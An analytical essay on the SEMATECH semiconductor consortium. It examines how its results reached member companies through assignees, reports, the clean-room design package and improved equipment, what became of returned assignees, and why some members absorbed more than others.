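Participants usually gave the Japanese threat as their main reason for cooperating. According to Browning and Shetler, everyone involved said that cooperation on this scale required absolute belief that it was necessary, and at SEMATECH that belief came from fear for the industry's survival. Beyer and Browning (1999), in *Transforming an industry in crisis*, show that industry leaders promoted this view, presenting the future as a struggle against an unprincipled adversary. The agreement among participants is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since many of them may have been repeating their leaders' message.

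The timing is another reason to think the Japanese threat explains why the companies came to Austin better than it explains what they told each other there. Members were frightened of Japan in 1988, but they held back their leading processes then. By 1994, according to CSIS, American companies had 48 percent of the world chip market to Japan's 36, yet members went on cooperating. The next year SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative, through which 13 chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan prepared for larger wafers without any government money. They had a different reason to cooperate, because the new tools would probably cost the industry more than $10 billion to develop, compared with about $1 billion for the previous size.

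The rules also seem to have been necessary for much of the sharing, but not enough to produce it. Legal protection and a fair patent policy can remove an engineer's reasons for keeping quiet, but they don't oblige her to explain how she fixed a fault. The 1984 Act had been in force for three years before the companies founded SEMATECH. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced Moore's session at the symposium, thought the consortium would probably not have formed without the government's participation, even if antitrust law had posed no obstacle. He said federal involvement made most companies feel they couldn't risk being left out. AT&T kept its process data to itself even though the Act was in force.

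Working side by side better explains why the engineers became more open, because they could hardly have learned how much they had in common any other way. But SEMATECH changed what they worked on in 1989, just as they were getting to know each other, and Ham and colleagues say that this made collaboration among the chipmakers simpler. The engineers may have talked more freely by 1992 because they trusted one another, or because discussing an unreliable pump was less risky than discussing a recipe.

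The choice of subject seems to have mattered more than the friendships, which probably helped most with problems that the companies were already willing to discuss. If trust had been the main cause, the members might have returned to the recipes once they trusted each other. They seem not to have done so, since the 300mm initiative, eight years after SEMATECH's founding, kept to the reliability and compatibility of production tools. This evidence is imperfect, because more than half of the initiative's members were foreign companies that had not been through those eight years together.

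## By what routes did results reach the member companies?

A member company benefited from the work in Austin only when one of its own fabs changed what it did. SEMATECH tried many ways of getting results into those fabs. GAO listed assignees, the Executive Technical Advisory Board and other technical boards, visits by members' engineers, workshops, seminars, reports and videos. Mayer (1990), in *SEMATECH 1990*, also describes teams from Austin that toured the member companies to learn what they needed and to promote SEMATECH's results. By his count, SEMATECH had hosted more than 140 visits by technical delegations, held more than 150 workshops, seminars and advisory meetings, and circulated 200 technical documents.

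These counts measure activity, and a company could send people to a dozen workshops without changing how it made wafers. Whether a result got into a fab depended a good deal on whether it was in an engineer's memory, written down, or built into a machine the company bought.

### People

Suppose an engineer from Motorola spends two years in Austin working on plasma etching, which uses an electrically charged gas to cut the circuit pattern into the wafer. She notices that the etch becomes uneven some time before the machine's readings show a fault, and she learns to recognize the early signs. Before she can ask her old colleagues for a trial, she has to find out whether Motorola's etcher behaves the same way, since it may be another model or etch a different film. If the trial works, she writes a new cleaning schedule and teaches the technicians on each shift to recognize the early signs, which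 are harder to put in writing than the schedule.

The transfer can fail before any trial begins. The fab may not own that kind of etcher, or the engineer may return to a job that doesn't involve etching.

SEMATECH also received short-term visitors from the member companies, an average of five a day in 1989, according to GAO. If each stayed for one day, they spent about 1,250 days in Austin over a working year, compared with about 49,000 for the 197 assignees who were there that September. In a day, a visitor could see that a machine worked and perhaps ask about a particular fault, but could hardly learn to run it. Still, two executives told GAO that visits by senior managers had made their companies more confident that SEMATECH could help them, which may have made the companies more willing to listen to returned assignees.

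Transfers into Austin give a better idea of how much depended on people. When AT&T lent SEMATECH its process for static memory chips, it sent the manufacturing technology and test devices, engineers from two of its plants on temporary assignment, and wafers on which it had already completed some of the steps. IBM likewise sent people from its plant in Burlington, Vermont. SEMATECH finished its first static memory chips made entirely in Austin on March 27, 1989, less than six months after the first machines went in. AT&T and IBM knew these processes better than anyone, and neither relied on manuals alone. (Nobody tried manuals alone for comparison, so it is unclear how much the visiting engineers speeded things up.)

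AT&T's secrecy then kept SEMATECH from passing the detailed process data on to the other members. But an assignee from another company who worked on that line presumably still went home with some sense of how AT&T did things.

### Documents

Results also reached members in written reports, which the project team in Austin wrote and SEMATECH sent to a contact at each company, such as its representative on one of the 14 technical advisory boards. The contact had to work out which of the company's engineers could use the report. One of those engineers then had to read it, decide whether the result applied to the company's own machines and chips, reproduce it in the plant, and get the procedures there changed.

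A report can go to every member at once and costs little to copy, but the contact who receives it may never pass it on. Even if the contact does, the report may lack something the reader needs. For its later demonstration lines, SEMATECH used generic processes designed for testing equipment rather than for making chips to sell. Mayer warned that these might omit steps or tools that a company needed for its own products. DARPA's project officer for SEMATECH told him that process technology was especially hard to develop and transfer in the abstract.

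Documents worked best when they could contain nearly everything the reader needed. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), the National Security Agency, which had its own fab, received 35 transfer reports between September 1987 and May 1991, on subjects such as installing equipment, gas specifications and monitoring vibration. SEMATECH could share software in much the same way. At least 8 of the 13 members that answered GAO's questions had adopted the cost-of-ownership model, and more than 100 suppliers had asked for the software.

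SEMATECH had less success with its early work on computer-integrated manufacturing, which links a fab's machines through common software. Three members were dissatisfied with the first efforts, which included a guide to the underlying concepts that SEMATECH published in April 1990. One of the three had more praise for a program that began that October. SEMATECH helped suppliers make their products compatible and combined them into complete control systems at two members' plants, work that the guide had mostly left to each company.

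### The clean room of November 1988

SEMATECH's first large transfer to its members was the design of its own fab, and GAO described this transfer in more detail than any other. The clean room is the hardest part of a fab to build. It uses filtered air, suitable building materials and strict working procedures to keep dust off the wafers.

Planning for SEMATECH's fab began in California in 1987. The assignees in charge held more than 20 workshops with member companies, equipment makers and materials suppliers on what a modern fab would need, so the members knew a good deal about the design before SEMATECH built anything. Construction began in February 1988 inside an existing warehouse in Austin and took 32 weeks. SEMATECH's former director of facilities said a similar project typically took two years, and he credited much of the speed to the contractors, one of which had already built fabs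 for his own company. A member that copied the drawings would not necessarily build as fast, because it might not have the same builders or a warehouse to start from.

In late November SEMATECH gave a complete set of the project's papers to the manager at each member company who handled facilities matters with SEMATECH. The set contained blueprints, drawings, specifications, schedules, logs and manuals, and covered everything from bulk gas distribution to the roof. Members could order more copies of individual documents from a catalog. More than 200 people from the 14 members and the Defense Department also came to Austin for a three-day workshop and a tour of the building.

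Afterward SEMATECH sent out an 11-hour video of the workshop, written answers to 194 of the participants' questions, and the participants' suggestions for improving the event. Most of the companies' questions were about construction costs, equipment specifications, and safety and the environment. The sharpest criticisms were that the tour should have been more detailed and better rehearsed, that there should have been more time for questions after each talk, and that participants should have received the printed material beforehand so they could prepare.

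The participants asked the 194 questions without having been able to study the material first, so some of the answers may have been in it. Their complaints are more informative about what the drawings left out. Their companies were getting a full set of blueprints, and they still wanted a longer look at the building and more time with the people who had built it. SEMATECH could meet some of this demand in writing, but a company with a new question a year later would have needed someone to call.

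SEMATECH officials told GAO that six members planned to replicate the technology in new or upgraded fabs, and that all 14 would use aspects of it. These were only plans, reported by officials who wanted the transfer to look successful. Using "aspects" of a design could mean anything from copying a whole gas system to adopting one safety rule. Better evidence came in 1991, when two of seven member executives told GAO that their companies had used SEMATECH's design and construction methods to build new fabs. GAO did not say whether these two companies were among the original six, and some of the other companies may not yet have had a fab to build.

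The package came too late for the National Security Agency, which had already approved the plans for its new fab at Fort Meade, Maryland. The agency did get some indirect benefit because its construction contractor, National Semiconductor, was a member of SEMATECH.

The clean room was about the best case SEMATECH could have had for sharing results through documents. Engineers can describe a building on paper far more fully than an etching process, and a company about to build a fab has an obvious use for the description. The members also had less reason to hide this knowledge from one another than to hide their process recipes.

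### Improved equipment

Mayer described two models that had guided SEMATECH since its founding. In one, SEMATECH would develop whole manufacturing processes in Austin and hand them to the members in large pieces. In the other, suppliers would develop equipment mostly at their own plants and test it in the Austin fab. Their sales would be "the main avenue for technology transfer." SEMATECH moved toward the second model in 1989, when it gave priority to the suppliers.

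Some results reached member companies through the equipment they bought. If a machine for depositing tungsten on wafers keeps damaging them, engineers run it until it fails, which can take tens of thousands of wafers, then find the cause, design a fix and start again. The supplier builds the fix into the machines it sells. A member company buys one, checks that it performs as promised, and adjusts the neighboring steps of its process to suit. Texas Instruments, for example, reported to GAO that after work at SEMATECH, a new way of clamping wafers in Applied Materials' tungsten machines had halved the number of defects. A company could get that benefit by buying the machine, without knowing why the old clamp had caused trouble.

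Some of the claimed savings were large. Improvements to a Genus tungsten machine were supposed to save more than $2 million a year per machine at full use, but that figure came from SEMATECH's cost-of-ownership model, not from a member's accounts.

Results could also stall on this route, often before the machine reached a fab. Companies may wait until they build their next fab to buy new equipment, so an improvement that arrives just after a round of purchases can go unused for a long time. In 1990 Mayer thought the world's leading memory producers had probably already chosen their equipment for half-micron chips, although SEMATECH did not expect to make such chips until late 1991. The supplier could also be late. The stepper maker GCA was behind schedule in 1991 and still had trouble with its lens, and three of the seven executives told GAO they were worried that GCA would miss its chance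 to sell the new model.

Chipmakers also had to be willing to try the machines. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990) suggested that Congress monitor the members' commitment to close, long-term relations with their suppliers, because the recovery of the American supplier industry would depend heavily on it. GCA's relations with its customers had almost ended. SEMATECH therefore planned to buy 15 to 20 GCA steppers, at about $1.6 million each, and place them with at least five members. The members would run the steppers on their own production lines, compare them with foreign machines, improve them and share what they learned. Their production engineers could then test a GCA stepper without first persuading their company to buy one.

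By 1992 some members were reporting large changes in their purchases. Motorola said almost 80 percent of the equipment in its newest fab would be American, although it had expected to buy most of it abroad. Intel planned to spend an extra $150 million on American equipment and materials. The companies told GAO this while Congress was considering whether to extend SEMATECH's funding. They supported the extension, so they had reason to give SEMATECH the credit. But purchases are easier to check than opinions, and a company would be unlikely to spend so much on machines it had no use for.

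Non-members could buy the same machines. From 1991 members had only the right to order and receive them first. In its final report to the Defense Department, SEMATECH (1997) acknowledged that much of what it had achieved was in hardware and software that suppliers sold to non-members on equal terms, and claimed that non-members had benefited considerably. SEMATECH had a reason to claim this, because it was accounting for public money, which was easier to justify if the benefits had spread widely. GAO had found little sign of benefits to non-members in 1992, when much of the equipment was only just coming onto the market. The acknowledgment about equal terms is still fairly credible, because it was awkward for an organization that would soon depend entirely on its members' dues. SEMATECH said in the same report that it now had to put more emphasis on giving members a competitive advantage.

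### The interviews with seven executives

In 1991, GAO asked seven members of the Executive Technical Advisory Board how SEMATECH shared its results. Five named personal contact through assignees as the most effective route. One preferred workshops and seminars, including equipment users' groups and studies of competitors, and one preferred reports with documentation. All seven said that SEMATECH's research had helped improve their companies' operations and gave examples of what the companies had used. The entries in the last column of the table are inferred from the nature of each item.

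| What companies had put to use | Executives who mentioned it | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for evaluating and improving equipment | 4 | People and documents |
| Design and construction methods for fabs | 2 | Documents and workshops |
| Tools and methods for controlling defects and managing yield | 2 | People, documents and software |
| Virtually all the machines from SEMATECH's equipment improvement program | 1 | Equipment |
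| A system for modeling a factory, and measures of production | not given | Software and documents |
| A system that injects ozone into a fab's water to control bacteria | not given | Equipment |
| A GCA stepper | not given | Equipment |

The executives came from Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. GAO chose them to cover different kinds and sizes of business, but also by availability, so it may have missed executives with little interest in SEMATECH. All seven sat on the consortium's board, so their praise for its results was partly praise for their own oversight. They also gave GAO opinions rather than measurements such as a count of the changes in their fabs that had begun with an assignee.

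None of the executives named equipment as the most effective route, although many of their examples involved it. This may be because GAO asked about SEMATECH's process for sharing "technological data," a phrase that probably wouldn't make them think of equipment such as a stepper. Their answers are a reasonable guide to how they ranked people against documents, but don't show that people mattered more than equipment.

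### What was left for people to carry

A company that bought an improved machine still had to work out how to make good chips with it. Intel and Motorola might install the same stepper, but each had its own sequence of manufacturing steps, so settings that suited one could ruin wafers at the other. Under its plan for 1993 to 1997, SEMATECH would supply individual process steps and generic methods, and the members would fit them into their own proprietary processes.

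One member told GAO that it had adopted SEMATECH's procedure for getting a new machine ready for production. Its engineers used statistically designed experiments, which typically vary several settings at once in a planned pattern, to find the best way to run the machine, then measured what it could do in a marathon run. An engineer can learn this procedure from a report, but one who has already carried it out on the same model of machine will also know which settings are worth varying and which odd readings to ignore.

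Two military laboratories combined all three routes. The National Security Agency and the Naval Command, Control and Ocean Surveillance Center sent assignees to SEMATECH's project on GCA's advanced stepper, and were among the first to receive the machine. By 1992 those assignees were back at their own facilities, overseeing lithography with it. The naval center also planned to use SEMATECH's half-micron process and its written method for qualifying the stepper, and expected this to save a good deal of time and money. GAO did not compare these facilities with a fab that bought the same stepper but sent nobody to Austin, so it could not tell how much the returned assignees added.

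Suppliers also needed people to tell them what the fabs wanted. Silicon Valley Group had tried to develop 28 subsystems at once for a machine that processes the light-sensitive coating on wafers, because several chipmakers had asked for their own modifications. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests and made the top ten the standard system, which cut nine months from the development time. To rank them, the team had to know which requests a working fab could wait for.

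Under the new strategy, the value of an assignee's knowledge depended more on which equipment her company bought. An engineer who had spent two years working with a GCA stepper would be very useful to her fab if it had installed one, but much less so if it had ordered from Nikon while she was away.

Rockwell noted that American suppliers had to compete worldwide, which meant selling their advanced machines to Japanese chipmakers. It thought the Japanese companies' manufacturing discipline would leave American companies little advantage from the same equipment. If Rockwell was right, members could stay ahead of other buyers only by installing the machines sooner or running them better. Some non-members apparently wanted help with this too. Four of the ten non-member executives who spoke to GAO for its 1992 review said SEMATECH could help them most by sharing information about its research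 program or giving them access to its seminars, workshops and technical papers.

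## What happened to assignees after they went home?

An assignee could help her company after her term only if she went back, stayed, and had a job where she could use what she had learned. GAO looked at former assignees for its 1989 and 1992 reports. It learned whether they went back and whether they were glad they had gone to SEMATECH, but very little about their later work.

### The first 41 departures

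In 1989 GAO asked SEMATECH to review its records of the assignees who had left by the end of June and find out where each had gone and why. Of the 41 who had left, only 12 had finished their terms and returned as planned.

| Reason for leaving SEMATECH | Number | Share | Back at the member company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the term and returned | 12 | 29% | Yes |
| Start-up staff who would not move from California | 9 | 22% | Not stated |
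| On temporary assignment | 8 | 20% | Not stated |
| Retired or resigned from the member company | 8 | 20% | No |
| Did not fit in | 3 | 7% | Yes |
| Left early for a job the member company offered | 1 | 2% | Yes |

The companies lost the eight assignees who retired or resigned, along with whatever they had learned. GAO did not separate retirements from resignations, but most of the eight probably resigned, because few engineers at the career stage SEMATECH wanted are close to retirement.

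For another 17 people, GAO gave the reason they left but not where they went. The nine from the start-up team had said they would leave if SEMATECH moved to another part of the country. Intel and several other members had their headquarters near the team's offices, so some of the nine may have gone back to their old jobs. The eight on temporary assignment may have resembled the engineers AT&T and IBM sent to set up the processes those companies had lent, who had more to teach in Austin than to learn. At least 16 of the 41 therefore went back to their companies, and as many as 33 may have.

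SEMATECH did most of its early hiring during 1988, so almost everyone who had come for the normal two years was still in Austin in June 1989. A count of people who had left by then would mostly include people on short assignments and people who left early, so these figures don't mean that members lost a fifth of the people they lent. The 12 who finished must have either joined in the first half of 1987 or agreed to shorter terms.

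It is fairer to compare the eight with everyone who had served, which was about 240 people counting the 41 and the 197 assignees in Austin that September. By then, roughly 3 percent had left their companies. That understates the eventual loss, because most of the 240 still had months to go in Austin and had not yet faced what job they would get at home. But some of the eight would have left their companies even if they had never gone to SEMATECH.

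### The 19 interviews

GAO interviewed 19 of the 79 assignees who returned to their companies between June 1, 1990, and May 14, 1991. Of the 19, 14 rated their time at SEMATECH as valuable or very valuable, and 13 rated it as valuable or very valuable for advancing their careers in their companies. Almost all said they would accept the assignment if they had to decide again.

Fourteen out of 19 is 74 percent, but a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. If GAO had drawn the 19 at random from a very large group, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 51 to 88 percent (by the Wilson method). Adjusting for the fact that the 19 were almost a quarter of the 79 narrows it slightly, to between 54 and 87 percent. For careers the share is 68 percent, and the interval without that adjustment runs from 46 to 85 percent, so fewer than half of the returned assignees may have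 thought SEMATECH had done much for their careers.

Such intervals allow only for chance in drawing the sample. In reporting these answers, GAO does not explain how it chose the 19 people. If it talked to whoever was easiest to reach, or to people their companies suggested, the true share could lie outside the interval. Without any assumption about the other 60, the share of the 79 who found the assignment valuable could be anywhere from 18 percent (14 of 79) to 94 percent (74 of 79), though neither extreme is likely.

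The answers may be too favorable. All 79 had returned to their companies, so the count left out anyone who resigned while in Austin. GAO would also have had a harder time finding an engineer who came home, disliked her new job and quit a few months later than one who stayed.

The dates point the other way. An assignee who came home in those months after a normal term had arrived between the middle of 1988 and the spring of 1989, too early to take many finished results home. Given that, 14 out of 19 is rather good, and later assignees may have had more reason to be satisfied. (It is also possible that starting a consortium was more exciting than working in an established one.)

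Five of the 19 assignees did not call the assignment valuable, but almost all of the 19 would have gone again. If "almost all" means at least 17, then at least three of those five would have gone again. They may have found the assignment moderately useful, or they may have liked the work or living in Austin, which would not necessarily have benefited their employers.

### Whether anyone used what they knew

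GAO's figures for the two groups do not show whether companies placed returned assignees where they could use their knowledge, or whether anything changed in the fabs as a result. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for that information. Suppose two engineers return to the same company. One rejoins the etching group, gets permission for a trial and changes the cleaning schedule on every shift, but the company passes her over for promotion and she says the assignment did little for her career. The other becomes a planning manager at headquarters and never works in a fab again, but rates the assignment very valuable and so would count as the success on the career question.

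A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose a company lends 100 engineers and 90 finish their terms. A year later, 80 percent of those 90, or 72, are still with the company. Half of the 72 have jobs that involve what they worked on in Austin, and half of those, or 18 engineers, get their fab to change something. Keeping 90 percent of returned assignees instead of 80 percent would raise that number to about 20. With retention still at 80 percent, placing three-quarters of those who stay in suitable jobs, instead of half, would raise it to 27.

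In this example, the company loses more to poor placement than to resignations. The real figures could be quite different. GAO's evidence mostly covers the first two steps, finishing the term and staying with the company, so it doesn't show how many engineers got through the other two.

Suitable placement also depended on timing. If a company put off buying new equipment until its next fab, a returned assignee could join the right group two years too early and have moved to another job by the time the machine arrived. The best-documented case of good placement is the two military laboratories, whose assignees returned to the GCA stepper they already knew.

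No study seems to have followed a group of assignees for several years and recorded their jobs and what they changed. There has been little research on SEMATECH, and it has generally been about other questions. Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, told the National Research Council symposium that economists regarded SEMATECH as the leading model of a joint research venture between government and industry, but that the only empirical study of any significance had flaws. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes a study by Link, Teece and Finan that calculated the members' return on a sample of projects.

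In *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, Benzmiller (2011) reconstructed events and interviewed participants to find out what DARPA gained from SEMATECH, not what became of the assignees. He concluded that the government received no tangible return on its investment, although DARPA had helped the consortium succeed commercially. Browning and Shetler's book and the participants' own recollections may well describe individual careers, but they can't show what share of all the assignees found suitable jobs, because historians choose whom to interview.

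### A fusion engineer's account

Dave Rasmussen, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was among the first people the Oak Ridge manufacturing centers sent to SEMATECH. *Oak Ridge Centers for Manufacturing Technology* (2011), a column from the nearby Y-12 nuclear weapons plant, includes a letter in which he says the experience changed his career path. Shortly after he returned, he became the leader of a large group of fusion technologists. He later also took charge of the heating, fueling and vacuum systems in the American part of ITER, an international fusion reactor.

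Rasmussen remembered SEMATECH as hectic, and he had to learn to gather information and make judgments in time for them to be useful. He was still drawing on that experience at ITER, a fusion program where the partners' skills, cultures and priorities differed even more than they had in Austin. He did not mention using anything he had learned about making chips, which he was unlikely to need there.

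Rasmussen's case is only a rough guide to what happened at Motorola or Intel, because Oak Ridge was not a member company and had no chip factory to send him back to. The column was also meant to promote the centers' work through success stories, though Rasmussen did have criticisms. He thought SEMATECH's top-down planning had given it the focus it needed but had discouraged some creativity and risk-taking, and that relations within teams could be difficult.

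The same column quotes his colleague Ken Tobin, who worked with SEMATECH on computer vision, but does not describe him as an assignee. Tobin's group developed software to classify defects and search archives of production-line images. It licensed some of this software to Applied Materials and to member companies, and was still receiving royalties from another licensee in 2011. Licenses and royalties leave records that an outsider can count, unlike the habits Rasmussen brought home.

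Tobin said he became a corporate fellow largely because of his work with SEMATECH and the chip industry, but that it was hard to say what would have been different without such collaborations. The engineers who answered GAO's questions likewise could not know how their careers would have gone if they had stayed at their home companies.

An executive whom GAO interviewed in 1991 described a benefit much like Rasmussen's. He said that working with engineers from other companies gave assignees a broader perspective, which would help their own companies make better decisions. An engineer keeps that perspective when she changes jobs, and it may be more useful to a manager who chooses equipment for three fabs than to someone who runs one machine. But if her company promotes her out of the fab, most of what she knows about how a particular etcher behaves before it fails goes unused unless she teaches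 it to somebody first.

This makes it hard to interpret the little that GAO learned about the jobs returning assignees got. In 1989 one senior assignee said that all four people who had returned to his company had received positions he considered career advancements. GAO does not say whether those positions were related to their work in Austin. It had interviewed senior assignees from four companies but reported such a remark from only one.

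### Promotion, or a job with a competitor

William Spencer, SEMATECH's former chief executive, says in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* that companies should have rewarded returning assignees with a promotion, a bonus or some form of recognition. When companies didn't, he says, their best people tended to leave, because competitors knew who the best engineers were and wanted to hire them. Spencer was speaking from memory and gave no figures. He also had a long-standing interest in persuading companies to treat assignees well.

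His account is plausible, though, partly because the assignments would have made it easier for competitors to recruit. During two years in Austin, managers on loan from Intel or Texas Instruments could watch a Motorola engineer work and learn more about her than they would from an interview. She would then go home with more to offer an employer, and more people at other companies would know it. The no-hire rule restricted only SEMATECH, so if Motorola gave her back her old job at her old salary, a competitor might easily offer her more.

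Her departure would hurt Motorola more than SEMATECH. If she went to Intel, her knowledge would stay inside a member company, and the industry might lose very little. Motorola would have given up two years of her work and then lost her as well. Because SEMATECH stopped reimbursing her salary when her term ended, Motorola had to decide for itself what she was worth.

Rewarding a returning assignee could also cause trouble. Her colleagues had kept the fab running while she was away, and some may have hoped for the same promotion. If she got it, they might be less willing to try the methods she had brought back, and she could change little without their help. A bonus might cause less resentment than a promotion, especially if it was for a method the fab had adopted. Spencer treated promotions, bonuses and recognition as alternatives, and there seems to be no evidence on which worked best.

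### The effect on the next volunteers

The jobs that returned assignees got could also affect who applied next, as SEMATECH's chief administrative officer had argued to GAO. An engineer considering an assignment can't easily tell what two years there would do for her, but she can look at colleagues who have come back. If they have better jobs than before, more good engineers apply and the company can choose stronger assignees, who should do better work at SEMATECH and bring more home. That makes it easier for the company to justify giving them good jobs too.

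If the first assignees come home to find that their old jobs are filled and nobody has planned for their return, ambitious colleagues will turn down assignments. The company then has to send people it can spare. Those people achieve less, so their managers have less reason to find them good positions when they return.

Either process would have been slow, with one full round taking about three years: two for the assignment and perhaps another for colleagues to see how the returned assignee was getting on. By June 1989 fewer than one assignee per member company, on average, had finished a term and gone home. Most engineers who applied in the first two years had no returned assignee to look at and had to rely on what their managers told them. SEMATECH's original five-year plan would have ended before the second round was complete.

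The 19 interviews suggest that careers were not the only consideration. Six of the 19 did not rate the assignment as valuable for their careers, but if at least 17 would have gone again, then so would at least four of those six. However, the interviewees had already chosen to go once, and they may have cared less about promotion than the colleagues who never applied. The chief administrative officer's argument is mainly about those colleagues, so a proper test would have to include engineers who decided against going.

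Mayer suggested in 1989 that the next annual report could judge the members' continuing commitment partly by the quality of their assignees. The jobs companies gave to returned assignees would have been a useful second measure. A company can easily praise its assignees, but it has a limited number of senior positions, and giving one to a returned assignee means refusing it to somebody else. The summary of Mayer's 1990 report gave the assignees' share of the technical workforce and the numbers of visits, workshops and documents, but did not cover the assignees' quality or the jobs they went home to.

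## Why did some member companies absorb more than others?

In 1992 GAO asked each of the 14 founding members whether it had got back what it put into SEMATECH. Their answers differed a good deal, although SEMATECH said all members had equal access to its technology.

| Overall return by 1992 | Companies |
|---|---|
| At least broke even | Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR |
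| Broke even or better on the year for the first time in 1991 | AT&T, Texas Instruments |
| Less than they expected when they joined | Harris, LSI Logic |
| Gave examples of benefits but no overall answer | Digital Equipment, Intel, Rockwell |
| Did not reply | Micron |

NCR said SEMATECH had helped it introduce new technology into its manufacturing 9 to 12 months sooner. Advanced Micro Devices expected to eventually get back twice what it paid, but that forecast was based partly on factory designs that SEMATECH had not finished.

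In all of these answers, managers were estimating value for money, not how much of SEMATECH's results their companies used. A company that paid $1 million and improved one process might have broken even, while one that paid $15 million and improved ten might not. The members wanted Congress to extend the funding, so the two complaints are more believable than the praise.

A company might have gained little from SEMATECH because it did too little research of its own to understand the results, or because its people resisted them. It might also have gained little because it had no new fab to use them in, or because it wanted SEMATECH to work on something else.

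### What a company has to know already

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, start from how individuals learn. People remember new things by linking them to things they already know, so someone who knows a subject well learns more of it faster. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. People need a good deal of practice on one kind of problem before that practice helps them with the next.

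A company learns through its employees, but its absorptive capacity is more than the sum of theirs. Often one person, whom Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, follows outside work and explains it to colleagues, who still have to know enough to understand the explanation. A fab without yield records can't try an assignee's statistical method until it has collected some. It also helps if the assignee knows which of the company's other fabs has the same problem.

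Research spending gives a company its own results and the ability to judge and use other people's. A company that stops its own work on etching because SEMATECH is studying it saves money at first, but a few years later it may have nobody who can tell which of SEMATECH's etching results apply to its chips. A company that has fallen behind also learns less from each new result, so it has less reason to invest in catching up. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company that fails to invest early may never develop this ability.

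They tested predictions from this argument by relating companies' research spending to the kind of knowledge behind technical change in their industries. The results give the general theory some statistical support, but they did not test which companies learned what from a consortium.

Cohen and Levinthal say that companies gain absorptive capacity from manufacturing and from sending people for advanced training, as well as from research. SEMATECH's founding members all made chips, and much of what SEMATECH studied was how to run a fab. A member with a well-run fab might have made better use of those results than one with a more famous laboratory but a badly run fab.

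### Paying twice for the same research

Companies have to repeat some of a consortium's research at home before they can absorb and apply it, writes David Mowery, an economist at the University of California at Berkeley, in *Collaborative R&D*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He adds that small firms may not be able to afford the cost of this work and of rotating staff to a distant site. Because of this repetition, he thinks one of the standard economic arguments for consortia, that they keep members from duplicating each other's research, may overstate the savings. He drew on the experience of participants in several kinds of joint research and gave no figure for how much work they had to repeat.

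Size would matter because larger companies had much bigger research budgets, even though SEMATECH's dues took about a tenth of the budget at large and small companies alike. Chipmakers typically spent about 10 percent of their sales on research, according to figures from the market research firm Dataquest that GAO reported, and dues were 1 percent of sales. At those rates, a company with sales of $100 million would have a research budget of $10 million and pay $1 million in dues, while one with sales of $1.5 billion would have a budget of $150 million and pay $15 million.

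If following one SEMATECH project properly cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure) for an engineer and machine time to repeat the important tests, following ten would cost either company $2 million. That is 20 percent of the small company's research budget and a little over 1 percent of the large one's. A small company paid lower dues because dues rose with sales, but it had to spend as much as a large one to understand a project.

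The $1 million minimum left companies with sales below $100 million worse off still. A firm with $40 million in sales would have paid 2.5 percent of that. New members also owed back dues for every year since SEMATECH began, a rule meant to stop companies from waiting to see whether it succeeded. By 1992 the board had agreed in principle to drop the rule, but it had not yet changed the agreement because no company had seriously applied.

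Small chipmakers that never joined SEMATECH told Irwin and Klenow they could not spare their best engineers. This fits Mowery's argument well, but it helps explain which firms became members and gives little evidence about why some members used more of the results than others. At best, it hints at what the smallest members faced.

Small companies do not always have to do the duplicate work themselves. Spithoven, Knockaert and Clarysse (2009), in *Open innovation*, studied Belgium's collective research centers, which serve whole industries such as textiles, cement and paint. Many small firms in these industries cannot screen outside ideas on their own. The centers do part of this for them by monitoring new technology, passing on what is useful, and doing research. This suggests that companies can build some of their absorptive capacity jointly.

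I doubt that chipmakers could have relied on this to the same extent.

Spithoven and colleagues note that Cohen and Levinthal were skeptical about building absorptive capacity outside the firm, because some of the information is specific to each company. An outside center could not have worked out how a result fitted a member's proprietary process, which it was not allowed to see. GAO suggested an associate program that would let smaller chipmakers take part in some of SEMATECH's work. This would have made participation cheaper, but those companies would still have needed employees who could use what they learned.

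### Two assignees or thirty-eight

Cohen and Levinthal argue that when technology is changing fast and nobody knows where in a company outside knowledge will be useful, the company should expose a broad range of its people to that knowledge rather than rely on a single gatekeeper. If they are right, the member with 38 assignees in Austin should have found uses for more of SEMATECH's results than the member with two.

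Nobody seems to have checked whether companies that sent more assignees absorbed more of SEMATECH's results. GAO published the range of assignees per company but not each company's number, and it did not count the results each company adopted. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because companies with more assignees were generally larger, with more fabs, engineers and machines. The National Academies study found only three studies of SEMATECH with any claim to rigor, so there is little other evidence.

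The companies' own assessments fit the theory only loosely. IBM, the largest American producer, was satisfied. AT&T had Bell Laboratories but did not break even on a year's dues until 1991. NCR, which spent 12 percent of its chip sales on research, reported one of the most specific gains.

One possible reason is that a company that already knows a lot can judge outside results easily but finds fewer of them new. AT&T had supplied one of the two processes that SEMATECH first practiced on, so it probably learned little from watching others catch up. If so, the companies that gained most may have been those that knew enough to use the results but not enough to have produced them already. This is speculation, since the verdicts of a dozen companies are too few to test it.

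In-house research probably also mattered less after SEMATECH turned to equipment in 1989. According to Spithoven and colleagues' summary of their theory, Cohen and Levinthal expect a company's own research to add little to its absorptive capacity when the learning is easy. The tungsten machine with the better wafer clamp comes close to that case. Mowery writes in Issues in Science and Technology that much of what consortia do is closer to helping companies adopt technology than to creating it, and he gives SEMATECH's performance standards for equipment as an example.

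### Which machines a company owned, and when it needed new ones

The company that adopted virtually all of SEMATECH's improved equipment did so because it already owned and operated nearly all of those machines, its executive told GAO. Its engineers knew the machines, so absorptive capacity may have helped too, but a company with different machines could not have adopted as much, however willing or expert its people were.

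Another executive said that SEMATECH had not changed his company's purchasing plans, because it already bought 90 percent of its equipment from American firms. With so much American equipment, the company was well placed to benefit from improvements to it, even though it would look like a failure if judged by changes in its purchases.

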